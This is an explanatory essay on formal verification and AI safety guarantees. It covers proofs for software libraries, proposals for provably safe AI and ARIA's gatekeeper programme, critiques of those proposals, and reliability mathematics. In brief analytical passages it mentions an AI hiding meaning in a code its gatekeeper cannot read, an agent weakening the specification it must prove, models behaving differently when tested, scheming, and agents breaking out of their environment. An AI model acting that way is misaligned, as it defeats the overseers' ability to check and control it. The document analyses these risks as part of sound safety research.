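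and the intended label still wins when *δ* is larger than *η*. The difficulty is to find an *η* that is both certain and small enough to be useful. In the example, *η* is at least 1 and *δ* only 0.5, so the argument correctly fails. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit, as a more promising foundation for practically sound verification.

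Engineers could avoid this calculation for small networks with rounded inputs, such as Bak and Tran's, by running every possible input on the flight hardware, provided the hardware performs its operations in a fixed order.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

A project from October 2026 shows how much software formal proof can now cover, and how to state its limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a formal verification company. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing widely used software. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). By comparison, experts took about 20 person-years to verify seL4.

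Fuzzing needs a small test program, or entry point, that passes arbitrary data to a library. Claude turned these tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits, and with those that Anthropic states, the result is:

In a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, each of 239 compiled, single-threaded test programs built from the 123 libraries exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

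No amount of fuzzing could establish this, because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. A computer checks the proofs, so nobody has to read the 180 million lines to trust them, but people do have to read the theorem statements and judge whether the models of the processor and Linux are accurate.

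The properties rule out crashes and memory errors but do not require correct output. An image library could pass with a proof for every entry point and still turn a red traffic light green. An application may also call functions that the test programs never reach, or use several threads at once. Claude sometimes found and patched bugs before completing the proof, and in those cases the theorem covers the patched library, not a copy that a manufacturer installed before the patch.

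The processor is another limit, because many users run these libraries on x86 or Arm chips, for which the compiler produces different machine code. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, but work on it has begun. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete 64-bit x86 program running as a Linux process, including the standard C library built into it. Zellic and V12 used frontier AI models guided by human experts, and they intend to make the method reusable for other programs.

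## Promises of guaranteed safety for general AI systems

The no-crash proofs for 123 libraries cover programs that read and write bytes. Some researchers want to go much further and prove that general AI systems, which can write software, design molecules and persuade people, will not cause serious harm. Such a proof needs a mathematical description of whatever the AI can affect. For a braking controller, that means the road and the tyres, but for a general AI system it may include human bodies and economies.

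### Provably safe systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls mathematical proof "the only path" to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly any mental task. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Proofs are also much easier to check than to find, and one checker they cite is only 300 lines long. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program, require a proof that the program obeys certain rules, and trust only the checker.

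A program delivered with such a proof is called proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Tegmark and Omohundro add hardware that runs only such code. In their example, terrorists want to use AI to design and release a virus. The design software would reject any molecule without a proof that it is safe for humans, the graphics chips would reject uncertified AI programs, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require their own proofs. Most of the deployed programs would be ordinary code that a computer can verify, rather than neural networks. AI tools would produce this code by extracting what a network had learned.

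Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim that this is the only path on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that since a computer has finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must be breakable, and a hostile AGI may find out how. That is correct for a fully described finite machine. But for a DNA synthesiser and its customers, the axioms are somebody's description of them. If no proof exists, it follows only that some situation compatible with the description would break the property, and that situation may be physically impossible. Even a valid proof gives no protection against an attack that the description leaves out.

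One of their examples has this weakness. They consider it quite easy to specify formally that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. It is easy because the specification doesn't cover stolen credentials, which the engineers of DARPA's helicopter also had to leave out.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brought this and several related proposals together. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, but also Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex, and Jeannette Wing, who had dismissed claims to prove an entire system correct. The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system as having three parts besides the AI itself. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate,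 which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

This is close to the scheme for the zoo turnstile. The world model plays the part of *W*, the safety specification that of *R*, and the verifier tries to show that

*W*, behaviour of the AI ⊢ *R*.

Engineers need a world model to prove anything about outcomes, because without one they can prove only how an AI's outputs depend on its inputs, as was done with Reluplex. The model must also include every effect relevant to the specification. This is part of the definition, under which the model should also err on the side of including too much where feasible.

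Dalrymple and colleagues rank each part on its own scale, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
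| Safety specification (0–7) | None, or the impressions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or improvised tests | Fuzzing, or sampling that would eventually cover every input | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

The scales are separate, so a system could have a level 9 verifier and a level 1 world model. An announcement that mentioned only the proof would then report the best of the three grades and omit the low grade for the world model.

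The word "guarantee" here covers not only proof but also limits on the probability of failure, and even estimates that would become correct only with unlimited computing time. Such an estimate might put the risk at one in a million today and one in a thousand next week, so a safety case that relies on one should report how far the calculation has progressed.

The paper's eight example applications vary just as widely. One is translating software from one programming language to another. The main requirement is that both programs do the same thing, which engineers can state precisely, at least in simple cases. Another is stabilising the climate, for which the paper describes the world model only as "a model of complex climate dynamics under various intervention regimes". The specification for a medical AI begins with the requirement that it diagnose diseases precisely, a goal that has not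 yet been turned into a provable property. Dalrymple and colleagues say that some examples are ambitious and unrealised. They also drop the claim that there is only one path, and present their approach as one part of a portfolio that includes testing.

### Gatekeepers

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, designed a research programme around these ideas for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that understands the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps it within agreed limits. Building one would take three kinds of AI work:

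1. AI models help human experts to write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with the safety specification.
2. Other AI models search for a proof that the controlled system meets the specification, and a formally verified program checks the proof.
3. A training process adapts the controlled system so that such proofs are easier to find.

One suggested test case was balancing an electricity grid. A gatekeeper might approve a schedule for the power stations only if it came with a proof that, for every pattern of demand in the model, the chance of an overload in the next hour stays below a set limit. Approving one hour at a time keeps the proof manageable. Dalrymple and colleagues would add a monitor that compares the model with the grid's actual behavior, and a simpler backup controller that takes over when the two differ.

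Grid engineers can define an overload and measure demand, but it is much harder to specify what counts as harmful advice from a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this would take a very detailed world model, since the same advice can help one person and harm another. Critics of gatekeepers argue that a strict gatekeeper makes the AI useless, while nobody can prove that everything a permissive one lets through is safe. An AI might also hide its meaning in a code that the gatekeeper does not understand. The gatekeeper could reject whatever it can't interpret, but that would make it even stricter.

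ARIA promoted the programme as a way to get the sort of quantitative guarantees "we have come to expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation". Aviation does set numerical targets, but nobody has proved that an airliner will not crash. Airlines and regulators trust airliners because of redundancy, testing, maintenance and decades of accident investigation, along with proofs about a few components.

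### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson made that lack of precedent central to a detailed critique of both proposals in 2024. Dickson argued that a proof that a drone will never hurt people would be worth a fortune, yet no deployed physical system has one. The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars comes closest. Engineers used a formal tool to show that certain internal bugs would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

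This is good evidence against expecting such guarantees soon, though it does not show that they are impossible. The proofs about ACAS X and RSS do cover moving vehicles, under stated assumptions about how they move. Dickson also took the proposals to promise a failure rate of zero, which fits much of the 2023 paper, but the 2024 paper explicitly accepts guarantees that only limit the probability of harm.

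Dickson also objects that nobody has an adequate model of the things that matter most. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, one would have to predict what it does in a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A defender of the proposals called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the much narrower goal of building synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens.

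The defender is right about that suggestion. Such a machine needs a theorem of roughly this form:

for every order *s* that the machine accepts, *s* contains no sequence on the list *L*.

That is a property of text, and engineers could prove it with existing methods. Such a proof would be useful, although it would not cover a pathogen missing from the list. But the same paper describes an AI that verifies whether a sequence's "risk of harmful applications" stays below a limit, and Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs that designs are safe for humans. Dickson's objection applies to both of these broader proposals. The narrow machine may be feasible, but that is not evidence that they are.

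Even a perfect model needs accurate data about the current state of the world. Dickson cites a project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take more than a billion terabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede this point in a footnote, where they note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that cannot be deduced from physics, so researchers must infer them from observation and allow for the uncertainty.

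Even if a synthesiser comes with a valid proof, its buyer still has to establish that the machine has the same circuits as the one in the proof and no hidden modifications. The user of a chatbot on a distant server cannot even inspect the hardware. Dickson concluded that such proofs would need continual physical inspections, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped for certificates that mutually distrustful parties could check with minimal trust. ARIA now treats matching a proof to the actual system as an open problem. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof "actually pertains to the system in question".

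### What the replies establish

Omohundro replied to Dickson partly by appealing to physics. He argued that the known laws describe everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers already have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits that rest on those laws. This answers an older worry of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a proof might lose its relevance when physics is next revised. But Goertzel also doubted that anyone could carry out such a proof for an AI that runs on a feasible amount of computing power, and complete laws do not help with that. Other participants in the debate pointed out that engineers use a different approximation for each problem and correct it with measurements, rather than deriving the behaviour of a bridge, let alone a crowd, from particle physics.

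A better reply is that engineers can design new systems with verification in mind, so they don't need to verify arbitrary ones. The formally verified seL4 microkernel shows how well this can work for software. This approach doesn't help with cells, customers or voters, because nobody designed them.

Omohundro also clarified that his main aim was to protect infrastructure from AI attacks by verifying software, cryptography and chips, not to prove that something like a human brain always acts safely. This makes the project considerably more credible, since it resembles DARPA's work on the helicopter. However, it doesn't cover an AI running on its own hardware. Omohundro agreed that this problem was potentially huge, and said his intended end state would require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure. That is an assumption about international politics, which a proof checker can't confirm.

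Another participant, who favours proof-carrying code, distinguished between protecting a program and protecting everything else from it. Most fears about advanced AI concern the second. Programmers can prove that their software resists a large class of attacks, because the proof concerns code they control. But to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, they would need a description of every system it might contact.

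Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection about models. They argue that if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. But a plan has to work only once, along one path, whereas a safety proof has to cover every path the AI might take. They also argue that any method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit. This second argument is their strongest and also the best defence of RSS.

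Their remaining answer is to include the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, then behaviour proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If a system takes one step a second and *ε* is one in a million, the guarantee is about 92 per cent for one day and 7 per cent for 30 days. A guarantee of 99.9 per cent for a single day would require an *ε* of about one in 86 million. These are minimum figures, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm. But all the uncertainty in them comes from *ε*, which engineers can estimate only by comparing the model with the world.

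### Self-driving cars "modulo assumptions"

David Manheim offered a more modest example, arguing that self-driving cars could be provably safe in a limited sense, using RSS for the driving rules and ordinary engineering analysis for brakes and sensors. An early version stated that such cars would "only have accidents" if their sensors were wrong. A critic objected that roads can be slippery and that pedestrians do not follow RSS. Manheim changed "have" to "cause", which brings the sentence much closer to the theorem but makes it depend on RSS's special definition of causing an accident.

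The computer scientist Tom Dietterich replied that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because to recognise every new kind of object or behaviour, a car would need a perfect measure of its own ignorance. He suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from", and measuring progress by how much researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim agreed and renamed his article. Another participant preferred "guarantee" to "proof", because a shop can guarantee a kettle without proving anything about it.

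Much of the disagreement was therefore about wording. Manheim and Dietterich agree on what a proof would show once the claim states its assumptions, and Dickson also expected formal methods to help make cars safer. A better name would not settle the remaining questions, but evidence could change the answers. People still disagree about whether anyone can model human bodies and societies well enough for a useful proof, whether a gatekeeper can be strict enough to verify and still let an AI do valuable work, and whether every powerful AI would be placed behind one.

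### ARIA changes course

ARIA's programme has provided some of that evidence. ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the programme's funding at £59 million. The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, a machine-learning team to adapt the most advanced AI models for the gatekeeper, and demonstrations in areas such as power grids and supply chains. In November 2025 ARIA stopped the competition to choose that team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team to the mathematical tools.

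ARIA then dropped its planned second call for projects on physical systems and gave priority to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. First-phase projects continue to their scheduled end. ARIA writes on the page that fast progress has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. This undermines the plan to make the world safe by putting powerful AI behind gatekeepers, because a gatekeeper protects people only from the AI behind it. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the revised thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient.

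None of this shows that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. ARIA gives urgency as its reason, and Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices. For now, the programme is working where world models are easiest to trust. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. In such a project, the world to be modelled consists mostly of messages and code, as it did for seL4. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

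### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

Omohundro reported in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and he predicted that this would make safety applications possible. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries largely support his prediction. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proving but doubted that it would help as much with modelling the world and writing specifications.

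The cost of a verification project has both parts. Suppose that a team needs 10 months to agree on a model and a specification and 90 months to prove the result. If AI makes the proof a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from 100 months to

10 + 0.9 = 10.9 months.

This saving makes many projects worthwhile that nobody would have attempted before. But another hundredfold improvement would save less than a month, because nearly all the remaining work is deciding what to prove. For example, one of ARIA's teams, which studies drug supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry as part of its modelling work, and a faster theorem prover would not have shortened those interviews.

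Ammann likewise concludes that as proof search grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore develops tools that show people hidden assumptions and surprising cases. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest asking AI for situations in which two proposed specifications give different answers, which is a good way to find out what one wants.

Making proofs easier to produce also makes it easier to mislead with them. When each theorem took years, researchers had a reason to choose an important one. A company can now ask its AI agents for thousands of theorems and advertise the total, even if most are trivial. ARIA expects AI systems to find it harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true as long as the property is fixed, but an agent that may also edit the specification can weaken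 what it has to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep control of the specification, with AI only assisting, and this advice has become more important as proofs have become easier to produce.

### Rules translated from ordinary language

Some companies already sell products that turn written rules into logic. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service for building AI applications, compare a chatbot's answers with a company's policies. Suppose that a staff handbook grants parental leave to full-time employees after a year of service. A language model converts the sentence into a rule such as

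eligible ⇔ full-time and months of service ≥ 12.

Later, an employee describes her situation and the chatbot tells her that she qualifies. A language model translates the exchange into values for "full-time" and "months of service", and a logic solver checks whether the chatbot's answer follows from the rule.

The solver reasons formally, but it relies on translations of the rules and of each conversation, which are not formal reasoning. The company can review and correct the translated rules before using them. Each conversation is translated while the employee waits, and normally nobody checks the result. If she mentions that she went part-time in the summer and the language model misses it, the solver will reach the wrong conclusion through valid reasoning. Amazon's system can translate the same text several times and report an ambiguity when the results differ. This catches inconsistent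 translations, but not a misreading that is the same every time.

When Amazon released the feature for general use in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". The solver itself should be wrong less than 1% of the time, so this figure mainly measures how accurate the translations were on the policies and questions the testers chose. The words "up to" also mean that 99% was the best result, not a minimum.

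A buyer also has to ask whether the remaining 1 per cent is a share of the wrong answers or of the confirmed ones. Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and a checker confirms 8,000 of the 10,000 as valid. If it confirms 1 per cent of the wrong answers, 5 mistakes get through. If 1 per cent of the confirmed answers are wrong, 80 do. A vendor could truthfully advertise 99 per cent in either case. Amazon's researchers have reported more than 99 per cent "soundness" for this kind of system, meaning that it rarely confirms an invalid statement. A reader who knows the word from formal verification would expect it never to do so.

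Such products come closest to level 4 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for specifications, where rules are written in formal logic but depend on a trained network to connect the words to the facts. That can be a clear improvement on asking a chatbot to check itself. A safety case should report the translator's error rate, as it should for the interpreter in front of an automaton guard.

### Safety cases for frontier models

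The best-known published safety cases for the most advanced AI models rest on empirical evidence rather than theorems about those models. Google DeepMind's case about scheming is based on tests in which the model failed at tasks it would need to complete to scheme successfully. Published outlines of other safety cases rely on capability tests, monitoring and attempts by expert teams to defeat the safeguards. Dalrymple and colleagues criticise this kind of evidence because testers can miss a serious failure and a model might recognise a test and behave differently. Those weaknesses are serious, but nobody is presenting the tests as proofs.

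This could change as verified software becomes common around the models. A developer might soon run its agents behind a verified firewall, on an operating system with a verified kernel, using libraries proven not to crash. Each of these proofs would be worth citing in an argument that the agent cannot break out of its environment, but would not be evidence about what the model does with the permissions it has, such as the advice it gives or the code it writes for users.

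In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have long worked on assurance for critical systems such as aircraft, advised AI developers to start with more basic questions: what the system is, how good it has to be, and how far anyone should trust it. They worry that developers define the system too narrowly and say too little about which risks are tolerable. They also find that current methods lack theories that would justify predictions about a model's behaviour. Critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday products do, and Bloomfield and Rushby think everyday methods cannot simply be scaled up to provide it. They recommend a structured safety case that considers how much depends on the decision as well as on the system. A proof about a firewall can support one part of that case once the developer has decided where the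 system ends and how much risk is acceptable.

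## How much a proof can lower an estimated failure rate

Regulators often state acceptable risk as a failure rate, and the safety case must show that the system meets it. A theorem about a controller contains no failure rate, so an assessor who wants to give credit for a proof must first turn it into a probability. Software reliability researchers have worked out how to do this. By their calculations, a proof can provide as much evidence as a great deal of testing, but it rarely supports a claim of one failure in a billion hours by itself.

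### Three billion hours without a failure

*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains how the airliner target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is calculated. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10⁷ hours in total. If the fleet should complete its life without a catastrophe, and ten subsystems can each cause one in ten ways, each of those hundred ways can have a failure rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

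Suppose that software fails at a constant rate *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in *t* hours is e^(−*λt*). To have 95 per cent confidence in a target rate, engineers must test for so long that software no better than the target would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

e^(−*λt*) ≤ 0.05, so *t* ≥ ln 20 / *λ* ≈ 3/*λ*.

For a rate of 10⁻⁹, that is 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years. It equals the lifetime flying hours of 300 such fleets, and any failure or software change restarts the count.

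Butler and Finelli used the same model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a target as strict as SIFT's, they calculated that ten copies running side by side would take about 114,000 years to produce one failure. They also tried extrapolating from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs. For one program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

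Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees *t* hours without a failure should give even odds on another *t* hours without one. After a thousand failure-free hours, the observer should therefore have almost no confidence that the system will run for the next billion hours without failing.

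With faster computers, a laboratory that ran 10,000 simulated copies at 100 times real speed could collect three billion hours in about four months. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) points out that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results can be trusted. If the simulator leaves out a dangerous kind of input, running it for longer will not reveal the danger.

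### The probability that software is perfect

In 2000 Bev Littlewood, a reliability researcher at City University in London, suggested asking how likely it is that a program has no dangerous faults. Rushby developed the idea for formal verification. A program is "perfect" in this sense if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long people use it. It may still have harmless defects. Being perfect is different from being correct, because a correct program meets its written requirements, which may be wrong.

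Rushby defines the probability of imperfection by imagining all the programs that comparable teams could have written for the same problem with the same methods. The probability is the share of those programs that have a dangerous fault. This gives the term a meaning even though any particular program either is perfect or isn't.

A demand is an occasion on which the software has to act. The chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand splits into two parts:

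P(failure) = P(perfect) × P(failure | perfect) + P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect),

where the bar means "given that the software is". Perfect software never fails, so the first product is zero, which leaves

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect).

Suppose a proof leaves an assessor with a 1 per cent doubt that the software is perfect, and that imperfect software would fail on one demand in a thousand. The estimated probability of failure per demand is then 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵. At one demand an hour, this is ten thousand times the airliner target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If only the doubt changed, it would have to fall to one in a million to meet the target.

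The second factor is also hard to know. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that engineers who learned that a proof was wrong would still not know whether the program failed constantly or hardly ever. A cautious assessor can assume that imperfect software always fails, but then the estimated failure probability is the full 1 per cent.

The same 1 per cent compares much better over a long service life. Software known to fail on one demand in 100,000 has almost no chance of surviving a million demands, but software that is 99 per cent likely to be perfect has at least a 99 per cent chance, because perfect software does not fail however often it is used. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* gives two reasons for using the concept: it helps in estimating the chance of a lifetime without failure, and it can be used in systems with a backup.

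### Adding up the doubts

The 1 per cent in the example has to cover every step from the theorem to the delivered system. If an assessor doubts each of the five steps by 1 per cent, the chance that at least one has failed is at most the sum:

P(some step fails) ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.05.

If each of five steps carries a 1 per cent doubt, the combined doubt is at most 5 per cent, whether or not the doubts are independent. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. If one misunderstanding would invalidate all five steps together, it is only 1 per cent. It reaches 5 per cent when no two steps can fail at once. An assessor can therefore add the doubts without working out how they are related.

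A sixth doubt is that the proof contains a mistake and the theorem itself is false. Of the six, machine checking addresses only this one.

| Doubt | Effect of a machine-checked proof |
|---|---|
| The proof contains a mistake | Almost removes it |
| The property is not what people want | None, though writing the property precisely may expose the error |
| The model does not match the world | None |
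| The component is safe but the whole system is not | Reduces it only if the theorem covers the closed loop |
| The code does not match the model | Removes most of it if the theorem is about the compiled code |
| The delivered version is not the proved one | None, unless engineers rerun the proof on the new version |

Suppose an assessor has 1 per cent doubt about a handwritten proof and 5 per cent doubt from other sources, for a total of 6 per cent. Having a computer check the proof might cut the 1 per cent to 0.001 per cent, which would lower the total to 5.001 per cent. Extending the proof to the compiled code could lower the total by nearly another percentage point. After that, a better proof checker would make almost no difference.

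Rushby ranks the dangers of verification in a similar order. The largest is that engineers formalise the requirements, design or assumptions wrongly, so that the theorem "may not mean what we think it means". Gaps in what the proof covers come second. Faults in the proof tools are "a distant third". In 2009, Rushby knew of no case in which such a fault had produced a false theorem that was then used elsewhere. For a simple, thoroughly examined program, Rushby thinks an assessor could reach a doubt of about 10⁻⁴ for each of the first two dangers and 10⁻⁵ for the tools.

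These figures leave out wrong requirements, which Rushby believes are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. The stated reason for excluding them is that such an error would undermine the entire safety case, not only the verified program. Excluding them is reasonable when judging the verification work, but an estimate of the system's failure rate has to include the chance that the requirements are wrong.

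### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

A modest probability of perfection is most useful when the verified software is a backup. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses the example of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody expected it to be free of faults. The secondary is much simpler and does not rely on software.

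Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The reactor is in danger only if both fail on the same demand. B can fail only if it is imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*_A × *p*_B,

where *p*_A is the chance that A fails on a demand and *p*_B is the chance that B is imperfect. With *p*_A = 10⁻³ and *p*_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵. The arithmetic matches the single-program example, but the evidence is better. There, 10⁻³ was a guess about how a flawed program would behave. Here it is the failure probability of channel A, which engineers can support with about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure.

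The two probabilities can be multiplied because A's failure is an event on one demand, while B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design. If both probabilities are known, learning that A has failed does not change the probability that B contains a fault.

The failures of two ordinary channels are both events on the same demand, and some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of demands are difficult, that each channel fails on a tenth of those, and that neither fails on the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in a thousand, and multiplying gives one in a million. But both face the difficult demands together, so the true figure is

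0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴,

a hundred times higher. This is the same trap as in RSS's argument about independent sensors. The correct formula adds a term for how far the channels find the same demands difficult, the covariance, and engineers seldom know its value.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could establish this independence to the degree airliners need, because the joint failures that matter are too rare to show up in a test.

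Littlewood and Rushby's bound has conditions too. The channels must share very little machinery, and B's "perfection" must refer to the right safety property. Assessors also do not know *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and a discovery about one may change their opinion of the other. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the reactor, B's developers may have made the same mistake. To absorb such shared causes, Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C*:

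P(both fail) ≤ *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for *C*, which doubles the result in the example to 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better testing and proof lowered both *p*_A and *p*_B to 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵.

In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The fuel computer in charge was giving the right commands but could not send them to the pumps. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one mistaken idea about how to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy, the kind of shared cause that *C* stands for.

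A backup can also act when it should not. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots struggled to recover. The monitor worked as designed, so proving that it met its design would not have helped. A reactor can usually tolerate an unnecessary shutdown, but a backup for a car also needs a low rate of false alarms.

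### Can anyone assess a probability of perfection?

The obvious objection to lowering an estimated failure rate because of a proof is that nobody can measure how much to lower it. Littlewood and Rushby concede that there is "no experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection". Littlewood and Strigini complain in their 2011 review that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

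Even good records would support only modest numbers. In 1993 the same two researchers considered a development method that had succeeded in all *n* of its past uses. For an assessor with no other information, the chance that it fails next time is

1/(*n* + 2).

To justify a 1 per cent doubt from the track record alone, engineers would need 98 comparable verified systems with no dangerous fault in any of them. To justify Rushby's figure of 10⁻⁴, they would need nearly 10,000. An assessor who claims such a figure must therefore rely mostly on close examination of the particular program, and on their own judgement of how much confidence that examination justifies.

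Some experienced engineers oppose such numbers altogether. Littlewood and Strigini report that practitioners they respect see the demand for them as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. The worry is reasonable because a figure such as 10⁻⁴ looks like a measurement even when it is an opinion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a document that declined to give guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

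Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down. Engineers who prefer one set of practices to another must believe that it makes accidents less likely, which is already a claim about probability. If the calculation shows little ground for confidence before a system enters service, they consider that a benefit of the method. They also argue that proof and careful development are evidence that software is perfect, rather than that it fails at a particular rate. On this view, a standard that assigns 10⁻⁹ for following good practice is more precise than its evidence allows.

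These replies justify stating doubts as numbers, but they do not show that any particular number is right. An assessor can defend "a few per cent" much more easily than "one in ten thousand", and should check whether the conclusion still holds if the doubt is ten times larger.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Ordinary Bayesian calculations make false precision worse, because the assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate before testing begins. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, for example that the system is 99 per cent likely to be perfect. The method then searches all the complete sets of beliefs that fit this statement and uses the one with the least favourable conclusion.

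Suppose the program with a 1 per cent doubt passes 5,000 realistic tests. If a flawed version would fail on one demand in a thousand, it would probably have failed a test, so the estimated failure probability drops from 10⁻⁵ to about 7 × 10⁻⁸. If a flawed version would fail on only one demand in 5,000, it could easily have passed them all, and the estimate is about 7 × 10⁻⁷. Even rarer failures give a lower estimate. A conservative assessor uses the estimate for the worst case, a flaw just rare enough to escape detection in the tests, and so does not have to guess *P*(failure | imperfect).

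In this calculation, the worst-case estimate of the failure rate after *n* successful tests is roughly the initial doubt divided by 2.7*n*. With 1 per cent doubt, 3.7 million failure-free tests give an estimate of 10⁻⁹. Testing alone needed three billion for 95 per cent confidence in that rate. The two criteria differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how much a proof could reduce the testing needed if the 1 per cent figure is sound. With 5 per cent doubt, the number of tests rises to about 19 million.

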